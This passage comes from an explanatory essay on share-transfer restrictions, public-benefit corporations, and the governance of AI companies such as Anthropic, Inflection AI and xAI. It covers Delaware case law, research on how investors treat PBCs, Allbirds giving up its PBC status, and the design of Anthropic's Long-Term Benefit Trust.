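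In 2018 Holifield wanted to borrow $3.5 million for another of his companies. His units already secured a loan from XRI, and Morgan Stanley would not approve a second pledge, so he moved the units into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold one investment and whose owners can sell their interests in it. The SPV promised the new lender any money left from selling the units after XRI was repaid. XRI's chief executive had helped him work out the idea. XRI had all the documents by April 2019 but did not declare the transfer invalid until late 2020, after Holifield had defaulted on the XRI loan and XRI had tried to seize the units.

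The trial judge decided that the new loan was payment for the transfer, so the exception did not apply. He also found that XRI had acquiesced, which would ordinarily have made the transfer valid. But an earlier Supreme Court decision required him to treat "void" as final. He found that outcome inequitable and urged the higher court to reconsider, but it declined. Holifield was therefore still the legal owner of the units and the right person for XRI to notify when it tried to take them. He valued the units at $40 million to $50 million more than he owed. The court left open whether XRI had seized them validly.

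XRI was a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners can set most of its rules by contract. Valihura relied on Delaware's policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in LLC agreements, and she distinguished cases about corporations. In one of them, from 2011, a shareholder had transferred stock in breach of a stockholders' agreement, and the courts found that the other side had not ratified the transfer. Valihura pointed out that nobody in that case had asked whether ratification was available as a defence.

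Since 2014, sections 204 and 205 of the General Corporation Law have let a company ratify, or a court validate, many corporate acts that would otherwise be void. These sections cover the company's own acts, such as issuing shares, so they are unlikely to help someone who bought shares from an employee.

A clause that voids acts in breach of an agreement can still have drastic effects in a corporation. Simmerman, Sherman and Carpenter (2018), in *Stockholder Agreements*, describe a ruling that Roma Restaurant Holdings had issued stock invalidly because the issuance breached its stockholders' agreement. More recently, though, the Delaware Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat corporate acts as void. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that in January 2026 the court rejected a challenge to an agreement between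 the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder because the challenge came too late. According to *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges*, the court declined to hold that every breach of the corporation statute makes an act void.

The Moelis case concerned limits on a board's powers rather than a sale of shares, so it does not settle whether a company's acquiescence can defeat a "void" clause in a corporation's transfer rules. Someone who knowingly buys corporate stock in breach of such a clause will probably lose it, but has a better chance than Holifield had of arguing that the company accepted the sale.

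### One employee with 10,000 shares

Suppose an employee of a private Delaware corporation owns 10,000 ordinary shares, and an outside investor offers her $50 a share, or $500,000 in total. The bylaws require the board's consent to any transfer of shares "or any interest in them", and any transfer made without that consent is void. They also give the company a right of first refusal. These rules were in force when she received her shares, and the company notified her of them.

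Suppose a shareholder asks the board for consent to sell her shares to an investor for $500,000, and the board refuses. She keeps her shares, the investor keeps the money, and neither can do much about the refusal unless a court finds the restriction unreasonable. If they go ahead anyway, the company will leave her name on its register and keep sending her the dividends and voting papers. An investor who knew about the restriction probably owns no shares and has only a claim against her for the money. Valihura describes an older Delaware case in which the owner of a promissory note had sold it in breach of a contract. The buyer could sue the seller, but not the party that owed money on the note. If the company had failed to give notice of the restriction, and the investor knew nothing about it, section 202 would not let the company enforce it against the investor.

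Even if the board does not object to the sale, the company can use its right of first refusal to buy the shares itself. The employee tells the company the investor's terms, and the company pays her the same $500,000 within the period the bylaws allow, often thirty days. The company cannot vote the shares it holds, so everyone else's percentage of the vote rises. With 1,000,000 shares outstanding before the purchase, a founder with 400,000 would go from 40% to 40.4%. Some rules also let the company pass its right to an existing investor, who would then own the 10,000 shares and their votes. If nobody uses the right, the outside investor gets ordinary shares with the same restrictions attached.

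If the board refuses consent, the employee may try to sell only the economic gain, through an SPV or a forward contract. Both devices later led to disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic shares. With an SPV, she would transfer the 10,000 shares to the new entity and sell interests in it to investors, but that transfer also needs the board's consent. Without consent, the investors own interests in an entity that probably owns no shares, plus any claims they have against the entity and the employee.

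If the board consents, the SPV becomes the shareholder and its manager votes the shares. The investors own interests in the SPV, usually after fees, and have no direct rights against the company. The SPV normally counts as one holder of record however many investors it has, but it may not if it was used mainly to avoid the reporting rules. An investor may later sell an interest in the SPV without changing the company's register, so a company that wants to control such sales needs a rule covering indirect interests.

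Under a forward contract, the investor pays the employee $500,000 today, and she promises to deliver 10,000 shares once the restrictions end, usually after the company lists. Until then she remains the shareholder and keeps the votes, and the investor has only her promise. If the shares list at $80, she owes the investor $800,000 of stock, and if they list at $200, she owes $2 million, four times what she was paid. She may be tempted to refuse, and the investor would then have to sue. If the company fails, she keeps the $500,000 and the investor gets worthless shares. If she goes bankrupt before delivering the shares, the investor may have to file a claim alongside her other creditors.

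Ritter's divorce case suggests that such a contract would break this company's rules as soon as it was signed. Ritter wanted half the dividends her husband received on his Capital Group stock and half the proceeds if he ever sold it, but she did not ask to own or vote the shares. The agreement defined a "transfer" narrowly, as a change in the company's stock book, and Lamb accepted that her request did not involve one. But the agreement also prohibited owners from assigning or disposing of "any interest" in the shares, and he ruled that dividends and sale proceeds were such an interest. A forward contract that promises the shares themselves gives the investor at least as much as Ritter wanted. If the bylaws prohibited only transfers in the stock book, the employee would have a stronger argument that she could sign now and deliver the shares when the restrictions ended.

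Under some contracts, an employee pays an investor cash based on the company's share price and never delivers any shares. Since 2010, federal law has generally treated these contracts as security-based swaps, which sellers may not offer privately to ordinary individuals.

### Why listing frees ordinary shares

Private transfer restrictions do not suit a stock exchange, where buyers and sellers do not know each other and trades normally settle on the next business day. A company cannot vet each buyer or take thirty days to decide whether to match a price. Exchange trading also depends on every share of a class being interchangeable. A central depository holds most listed shares in its nominee's name and tracks how many belong to each broker's account, so nobody can tell which shares once carried a right of first refusal. Exchanges and the banks that sell a company's new shares therefore expect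 its ordinary shares to be freely tradable, and private companies usually write their transfer rules to expire at listing. Existing shareholders may then face a lock-up, an agreement that bars them from selling for a period after listing, often 180 days.

Ownership caps can work in a listed company because the company can enforce them after a trade. Real estate investment trusts risk losing their tax status if a few people own too much of them, so many listed ones limit each holder to 9.8% of the shares. Section 202 allows any shares above the limit to pass automatically to a trust. A listed company could use a similar cap to protect a mission, but it would have to persuade investors to accept the cap, and it would lack the conclusive presumption that protects caps adopted for tax reasons.

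An exchange lists a class of shares rather than the whole company, so a company can list its ordinary shares and keep its control share in a separate, unlisted class that still cannot be sold. Anthropic did this in November 2026. Investors can trade the listed shares freely but cannot buy the powers that belong to the control share.

Section 203 also gives a company some protection against takeovers. It applies by default once the company's voting shares trade on a national exchange or have more than 2,000 holders of record. A buyer who acquires 15% of the voting stock without the board's prior approval cannot merge with the company for three years, unless the buyer reaches 85% in the same transaction or the board and two-thirds of the other voting shares approve the merger. Section 203 can delay a takeover, but it does not stop the buyer from acquiring more shares and electing new directors.

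### Restrictions against the five routes

Restrictions on ordinary shares are most useful against an outsider who wants to buy control. While a company is private, a consent rule or an ownership cap can keep a buyer from collecting enough votes to replace the directors, or from acquiring the company one shareholder at a time. A right of first refusal is weaker because whoever exercises it has to pay the outsider's price, which at a high valuation may be more than the company can afford.

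Transfer restrictions do not protect against existing shareholders who change their minds. They can elect a new board without selling any shares. They can also approve a merger, which converts everyone's shares through one vote, so a rule that mentions only sales may not apply. Capital Group's agreement expressly covered transfers by merger. A company can also give power to outsiders without any shareholder selling, as MPower did with its lenders.

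Owners who can amend the charter can remove both its transfer restrictions and its mission. The restrictions also do not make directors care less about profit. They may increase the pressure on directors to pursue it, because employees and investors who cannot sell privately have more reason to push for a public listing, which would remove most of the restrictions.

A control share that nobody can sell is a stronger protection, because its holder can keep choosing most of the directors no matter who buys the ordinary shares. The holder can also replace directors who neglect the mission, if it is willing to. The holder needs a separate veto to directly block a sale of the company or a change to its stated purpose.

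Neither kind of restriction stops staff from leaving. Employees may stay for a while because they cannot sell their shares, but a competitor can offer to cover their loss. A company can make leaving more expensive by requiring employees who join a competitor to sell their shares back at a low price. Phixios tried this with Henry but failed because it had not told him about the rule in time.

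## Public-benefit corporations and their investors outside AI, 2013 to 2026

Founders in many industries tried the PBC form before any large AI developer did. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* reports that 55 companies became Delaware PBCs in the first three months after the law took effect in August 2013. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) reports at least 2,144 such companies across all states by April 2015.

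### Venture capital

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and owe their own backers a return, so they have reason to avoid a company whose directors may spend profits on something else. In *The Future or Fancy*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined whether these funds avoided PBCs. They got a list of PBCs from Delaware's Secretary of State, checked each company for outside funding, and took the details from PitchBook, a commercial database. They found 707 funding rounds in 295 companies between 2013 and 2019, worth more than $2.5 billion.

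Annual investment in the sampled public-benefit corporations grew from $139 million in 2014 to $871 million in 2019, though ten companies received more than half of the total. Lemonade, an insurer, raised $480 million. The sample also included MPower, the student lender whose rescue later led to the first ruling on the balancing duty. Nine of the ten investors that took part in the most valuable rounds were conventional, profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures, SoftBank and Andreessen Horowitz.

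PBCs still raised less per round than ordinary companies. The scholars compared 345 PBC deals with 21,984 investments that the same funds made in ordinary companies. The gap was widest in later stages, when companies raise the most.

| Funding stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies | PBC median as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 | 71% |
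| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million | 88% |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million | 64% |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million | 24% |

The difference remained when the scholars accounted for each company's age, industry and funding stage and the year of the deal. They suggest that investors may have been limiting their exposure to an untested corporate form. PBCs may also have gone into businesses that need less capital. The later-stage figure rests on only 75 PBC deals. The comparison leaves out every fund that refused to back any PBC, so it may understate investors' reluctance.

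Dorff and colleagues offer several reasons why profit-seeking funds invested in PBCs. Promising start-ups are scarce, so a fund may accept PBC status as it accepts other terms that founders want. The status may also attract customers, and PBCs that sold to consumers had raised an average of $13.7 million each, compared with $6.6 million for other PBCs. Shareholders of a PBC also keep the same powers as shareholders of any other company, which the scholars think greatly reassures investors. They conclude that the status was probably a secondary factor in investors' decisions.

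If funds invested because the status had little downside for them, their investment is weak evidence that a company can put its mission first and still raise capital. The data cover funding but not conduct, so they cannot settle the question. Dorff and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell sincere PBCs from those that used the label as advertising.

Investors might have looked for the difference in the benefit reports that these companies owe, but few companies wrote them. Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the law professor Haskell Murray, who found that only 8% of the benefit corporations in his sample had produced one. The sample came from four states whose laws set no express penalty for failing to report. The figure is old and does not cover Delaware, where a PBC has to provide its statement only to shareholders, so outsiders have more difficulty checking compliance.

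### The first listings

Laureate Education, which runs universities for profit, became a Delaware PBC in October 2015. In its draft prospectus, it said the move demonstrated its long-term commitment to students and society. According to Posner in *A “public benefit corporation” takes the IPO plunge*, it was the first PBC to file for a stock-market listing. Its shares began trading in February 2017. PBC status did not stop it from then selling most of the institutions in its global network. By the time of its *2022 Annual Report*, it had five left, in Mexico and Peru, and still described itself as a PBC.

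Lemonade, an insurer, listed in July 2020 and gives charities chosen by its customers some of the premiums left over after claims. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, listed in 2021 and donates a pair for each pair it sells. Dorff and colleagues point out that this costs less than it seems to, because the donated glasses are cheaper than the ones it sells. Both companies chose a public benefit that also works as marketing, and neither had to choose between its purpose and a large part of its profit.

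### Veeva asks its shareholders

These companies were PBCs before the public could buy their shares. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, had by contrast been an ordinary listed company since 2013 and needed its shareholders' approval to become a PBC. In January 2021, Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had approved the change.

Veeva's share structure affects how to interpret the vote. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, notes that the company had about 136 million Class A shares with one vote each and 15 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B therefore carried about 52% of the votes. But ordinary investors must have backed the plan too. If everyone voted, the 1% against was 2.9 million votes, or about 2% of the Class A shares even if all the opposition came from Class A holders.

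Veeva had asked its investors for very little, however. Management told them that conversion would not diminish their rights and could make revenue more durable, because customers would trust a PBC with systems they might use for decades. The public benefit in the new charter is "to help make the industries it serves more productive" and to create good jobs, both of which a successful software company would do anyway. At the meeting where they approved this broader duty for directors, shareholders also voted to elect the whole board every year instead of in stages, which made the directors easier to replace.

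United Therapeutics, a drug company, converted soon afterwards. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised both companies, calls them the first two major listed companies to do so. In 2021 shareholders at a number of other companies proposed conversion, arguing that investors who own shares in many companies pay for the damage that each company does to the rest. Faegre Drinker reports that most of the boards opposed the idea, saying that they already had enough flexibility, that the form was untested, or that converting would cost too much.

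### What listed PBCs wrote into their charters

Dammann, a law professor in Texas, checked how many listed PBCs had used their charters to add to Delaware's minimum protection. He found nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. All nineteen were Delaware companies. He matched seventeen of them with 340 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

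Only four of the nineteen charters required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a larger vote to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. None of the nineteen made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. The PBCs limited shareholder lawsuits as much as ordinary companies did and were no more likely to shield their directors from shareholder pressure.

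Dammann is more optimistic than these figures suggest. Nine of the nineteen companies had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually leave the founders in control, and twelve were certified by B Lab, directly or through a subsidiary. Counting these and the four supermajority clauses, he finds that sixteen of the nineteen (84%) used at least one meaningful signal of commitment. He concludes that legislators should let companies experiment before making the law stricter.

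The 84% figure is a poor measure of mission locks, though. Dammann acknowledges that founders' votes protect the purpose only while the founders support it, and that a certificate attests to past conduct. He also found that companies whose lawyers had worked on earlier PBC listings had stronger charters, which he takes as a sign that weak charters may reflect inexperience. But founders who wanted strong protection may have looked for experienced lawyers.

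His data also give a rough idea of how the stock market valued these companies. In their first year as listed PBCs, their market value averaged 3.87 times their assets, compared with 3.17 times for the matched companies. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seventeen companies only a very large one would have been. The PBCs did carry about half as much debt relative to assets as the matched companies, and they paid lower dividends. This is consistent with the theory that PBCs keep money back for their mission, but many of these companies were young and losing money, which could also explain it.

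### Etsy and the private certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how much weaker certification can be than a legal status. It became a Certified B Corporation in 2012 and listed in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware company. To stay certified, it would have had to become a PBC, because B Lab expects certified companies to adopt a benefit-corporation form where the law offers one.

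In May 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital publicly called on Etsy to cut costs and consider a sale. Etsy replaced its chief executive and laid off part of its staff. In November it announced that it would not become a public-benefit corporation (PBC) and would let its B Corp certification lapse. Management could make both decisions without a shareholder vote. If Etsy had already been a PBC, giving up that status would have required approval from two-thirds of the voting stock under the law at the time, though the status would not have prevented the layoffs.

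### Allbirds gives up the status

Three listed PBCs had ended their registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission by the end of 2023. Dammann does not name them or give reasons, but companies usually deregister when a buyer takes them private or they collapse. AppHarvest, an indoor-farming company that was among the ten best-funded in the venture study, went bankrupt in 2023. Allbirds is the best-documented case of a listed company asking its shareholders to end its PBC status.

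Allbirds sold wool shoes and named environmental conservation as its public benefit. Its chief executive called PBC status a "win-win for shareholders and for the environment". In B Lab's (2021) guide for company boards, Allbirds described attention to society's interests as right both "economically and morally". The company went public later that year at a valuation above $4 billion. By March 2026 it had agreed to sell its brand and other assets for about $39 million, less than 1% of that valuation (Bloomberg, *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million*, 2026).

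Two weeks later, instead of winding down, Allbirds announced that it would rent out computer chips for AI. Fortune (2026) called this a surprising move for a company with no experience in the field, and reported that Allbirds had secured $50 million to pay for it. But according to Allbirds' *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before they voted, the lender had provided $3.25 million and would add $2 million if shareholders approved the terms. The lender could choose whether to provide the other $44.75 million. It also obtained the right to appoint a new chief operating officer.

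Allbirds told shareholders that the new business would be "less focused" on environmental conservation, and asked them to remove that purpose and the PBC status from the charter. The board said it had considered the company's new strategy, the effect of the status on "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives", and other factors it thought relevant. It gave no example of an investor who had objected to the status or a deal that the status had prevented. Shareholders received a detailed table of the legal differences between a PBC and an ordinary company, including the loss of the balancing duty when someone offers to buy the company.

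The amendment needed two-thirds of all votes, although Delaware's default is a majority. That looks like strong protection, but the share structure made it almost worthless:

- 6,220,796 Class A shares had one vote each, for 6,220,796 votes.
- 2,540,381 Class B shares had ten votes each, for 25,403,810 votes.
- Two-thirds of the total of 31,624,606 votes was 21,083,071.

Class B shareholders held 29% of the stock and 80% of the votes, so together they could pass the amendment even if every other shareholder opposed it. Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 26,898,660 votes for the amendment and 28,038 against at the June meeting. The sale of the shoe business got 132 more votes in favour.

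The shoe business was losing money, so it would be wrong to blame this outcome on investors' greed. By the time shareholders voted on the environmental purpose, the company had already agreed to sell the products that gave that purpose meaning. Allbirds' charter does not bind the buyer, which can make the shoes however it likes. But the case bears out a doubt Fisch and Davidoff Solomon had raised years earlier about whether the benefits of the public-benefit form could last in a listed company when shareholders can so easily abandon it.

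### How far the record applies to AI developers

Ortutay notes that the listed PBCs are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies in the venture study together raised about $2.5 billion in seven years. Training a leading AI model takes far more capital, and a company that has to keep returning to investors gives them more chances to demand changes. Size could also strengthen an AI company's position, if investors want a stake enough to accept terms they would refuse from a smaller PBC.

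These companies' missions also differ from an AI developer's. Donating cheap glasses or making drug companies more productive seldom requires a board to turn down a large profit, but an AI developer that took its purpose seriously might have to delay its best product while competitors released theirs. Dammann observes that a company doesn't need to be a PBC if its purpose and profits coincide. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". As far as outsiders could see, none of the listed companies described here faced that test.

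Companies also chose the form themselves, so comparisons with ordinary companies are hard to interpret. Founders who expected their purpose to help sales had the most reason to choose it, and investors who disliked it could put their money elsewhere. If PBCs as a group had behaved better or earned more, the founders' motives might explain the difference just as well as the law does.

The voting arithmetic at Allbirds clearly applies to AI developers, because Delaware's rules for changing a charter don't depend on what a company sells.

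## Anthropic, Inflection AI and xAI as public-benefit corporations, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic, Inflection AI and xAI all adopted the public-benefit form before OpenAI did. Anthropic kept the status and added a control share. Inflection AI also kept it, but Microsoft hired most of its staff. xAI gave up the status after about a year but continued to claim it in court.

### Why Anthropic wanted more than PBC status

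Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware PBC. Willison (2026) compared versions of its charter and found that the first committed the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions use "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither wording would do much to settle a dispute, because a board could cite the duty to develop AI responsibly as a reason either to hold back a powerful model or to release it before a less careful competitor released its own.

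In 2023 Anthropic published its reasons for wanting a stronger safeguard than PBC status. It argued that PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to shareholders, and that companies often pay directors in stock. It also pointed to externalities, the costs and benefits that a business imposes on people who never agreed to them. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company, so the usual arrangement serves the public worse as a company's externalities grow. Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before.

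Anthropic's founders set out to create a shareholder with no interest in profit. In 2021, they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the founders' lawyers reworked it in the meantime. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create a class of control shares, called Class T, and issued them to the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also created a board seat for the new investors to fill.

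Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, call it a "purpose trust" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A purpose trust serves an aim, in this case the same as the company's, whereas an ordinary trust serves particular people, such as someone's grandchildren. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, including Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information, but the company may withhold it for certain reasons, such as customer confidentiality.

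Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare and extreme decisions, for instance by making sure managers test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

### The trust's seats

The trust was to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic made the increase gradual so that it had time to correct mistakes in an untried structure. It also reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

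Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, bought the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. A reader's comment on Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes a passage that sets the last stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the date fell in November 2024.

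The trustees moved more slowly. They were due to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. In November 2024 they gained control of a seat that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, already held, and left her in it, according to a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. In April 2026, about seventeen months after the final stage, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority of the board, which had grown to seven members.

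The trust also lost Matheny, who left in December 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and Christiano, who left the following April to work for the US government. Some time after May 2026, a commenter on LessWrong counted only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. The commenter thought the three understood foreign policy and economic disruption well but knew less about how people might lose control of AI.

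### The shareholder supermajority

Anthropic wanted a trust that investors could not easily undo, but it doubted that its first design was right. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third option a "failsafe" and said that the required vote would rise as the trust's power grew.

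It gave no percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found percentages in the charter, which at the time set two alternative tests for amending the clauses that protect the trust. Non-voting shares and the trust's own shares did not count toward either test.

| Period | Approval by separate groups | Or approval by all voting shares together |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A preferred shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% |
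| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares | 85% |

If Anthropic's seven founders held equal stakes, five of them would have 71.4% of the founders' shares and six would have 85.7%, so under the later rule any two founders could prevent the first test from being met. Anyone with more than 15% of all the votes could prevent the second from being met.

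The charter also required 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, to approve such an amendment. Once the trust had elected three directors, shareholders would have needed the support of at least two of them. This is much stronger protection than if shareholders could override the trust alone, and Stein-Perlman wondered whether Anthropic's public description referred to a different document, the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

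### The argument over unpublished terms

Stein-Perlman had raised the problem in May 2024, a few weeks before he read the charter. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trustees were able to do anything that shareholders disliked. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might make up the unspecified supermajority. Trustees who knew that investors could remove their powers might avoid conflict even if no investor ever tried. Stein-Perlman also suspected that Anthropic was hiding weak terms, because it had not published the percentages even though doing so would have done it little harm.

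Several readers thought he had overstated his case. One wrote that limits on a body's powers do not make it powerless, and put the chance that a simple majority of shareholders could override the trust below 5%. Another suggested a different motive for the secrecy. If the terms were strong, publishing them might alarm investors who remembered OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman. Readers also disagreed about what the firing showed. Some said OpenAI's board had real power and used it badly, while others said it had no real power because its decision lasted only four days.

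Later evidence addressed some of the worries raised in the essay, starting with the thresholds, which turned out to be high. An article that Stein-Perlman quoted in the LessWrong comments reported that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not count toward a supermajority. He had also worried about a clause that lets the company, and shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, "enforce" the trust. But a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take its trustees to court, so someone else needs that power. Stein-Perlman later passed on advice that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the trust's own rules. Even so, the clause gives the right to sue to the company and its investors but to nobody who represents the public, a gap that the PBC statute shares.

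His narrower complaint was correct while the documents were private. Outsiders could not rule out a term in the trust agreement that let shareholders dissolve the trust, or one elsewhere that required the trustees to appoint particular people. Anthropic published the trust agreement only in the autumn of 2026, as part of its stock-market listing.

### Anthropic in October 2026

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, ahead of the listing. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out the result on 7 October. The board had seven seats:

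- Holders of common shares elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei.
- Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust elected four, but had filled only three of the seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan. Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him.

Even this list required some guesswork. Anthropic had not announced who appointed Liddell, and loops attributed him to the trust by elimination.

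The empty seat left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. The charter lets the chief executive break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on most questions less than six weeks after Anthropic announced the trust's majority. The trustees could have regained the majority at any time by filling the seat.

An earlier version of the charter had also limited the trust's directors by requiring either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, which were listed in an unpublished agreement. The trust's directors could not have met that threshold alone with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), so they would have needed the support of a director elected by the shareholders. The September amendment removed the rule, although loops thought the private agreement probably still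 gave the investors' director some powers.

The same amendment merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. Anthropic describes Class T as stock that only the trust holds. The charter expressly does not count the trust's signing of a voting agreement as a transfer of the share, which suggests that signing one might otherwise count. The share can become an ordinary common share only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders agree. As loops read the charter, it no longer let shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement.

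The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a veto because the trustees can stop an action only through the directors they elect. Under the 2024 charter, they had five calendar days to do so when the company planned to sell or transfer stock carrying half or more of the votes.

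Anthropic's design mainly addresses one of the five routes, owners replacing the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, keeps the trust's right to elect a majority of the directors and adds share classes for founders and employees.

The trust does less to restrain directors who favour profit, and some critics think Anthropic's leaders have already done so. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of giving early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the limits of what AI can do, and then releasing models that did. Anthropic responds to such charges by arguing that safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which depends on commercial success. The charter's purpose does not forbid such models, and the trustees were never meant to supervise routine releases.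 To show that the company broke its legal commitment, a critic would therefore have to show that it acted irresponsibly, which is much harder than showing that it changed its plans.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives such critics public claims to check. Delaware does not require a public report, but Anthropic has promised to publish one every year. The report sets five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress, as the statute allows.

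### Inflection AI loses its staff

Advance notice of a model transfer might warn Anthropic's trustees of part of a deal like the one between Microsoft and Inflection AI, but not of the hiring of staff. Inflection, a PBC that made a consumer chatbot, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024) reported that Microsoft named Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, head of its own consumer AI business on 19 March 2024. Microsoft also hired his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's seventy employees.

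Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported the size of the payment. According to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, about $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and around $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to bring legal claims over the hiring. The $30 million works out to about $430,000 for each of the seventy people hired.

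Microsoft did not buy Inflection. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains that Microsoft formally purchased no assets and that its licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept its models and could still use them. Inflection stayed independent and switched from serving consumers to serving large companies. Suleyman and his colleagues continued to build consumer AI, but for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation whose charter names no public benefit.

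The investors had little reason to object. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* cites a source who said that Inflection was using the fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had put in. The fee alone could not have paid everyone at that rate, since 1.5 times the $1.3 billion raised in 2023 is $1.95 billion. But it let investors in a private company get cash without any shareholder selling shares.

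This is the fifth route, in which a company's staff and assets leave. None of the tools described so far would have stopped it. No shares changed hands, so a transfer restriction would not have applied, and nobody replaced the directors or amended the charter. The board had to consider the public benefit before it granted the licence, but it could reasonably have decided that the staff would go anyway and that $650 million was better than nothing. A safe harbor like Delaware's would probably have protected that decision, and the shareholders who could have challenged it were receiving the money.

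A trust like Anthropic's might have refused to let the board sign the licence or waive the legal claims. That would have made the deal less attractive to Microsoft, which apparently thought the waiver worth paying for, but it could not have made seventy people stay. Some lawyers thought competition regulators might take an interest because the deal looked so much like an acquisition, but those regulators have no duty to preserve a company's mission.

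### xAI drops the status

Elon Musk started xAI in Nevada as X.AI Corp., an ordinary for-profit company formed on 9 March 2023, and its filing history lists no amendment as of 14 April (Nevada Secretary of State, 2023). Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates xAI's change into a benefit corporation to that April, which would mean the second half of the month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* pointed instead to a filing from late November. The institute gives the fuller account of the company's filings, and reporters picked up the story only in December, so they may have been looking at a later document.

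In its Nevada filing, xAI stated its purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups*. The wording closely follows the model act's definition of a general public benefit, so xAI promised no more than the legal form requires, and nothing specific to AI. The status did require xAI to undergo a yearly outside assessment and publish the results, as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* noted.

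In May 2024, about thirteen months after becoming a benefit corporation, xAI amended its charter again to end that status and did not announce it. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote for this, but xAI had no independent holder of a control share who could refuse. xAI still described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and did so again as late as May 2025. The Future of Life Institute does not establish whether xAI meant to mislead the court or its lawyers had failed to check.

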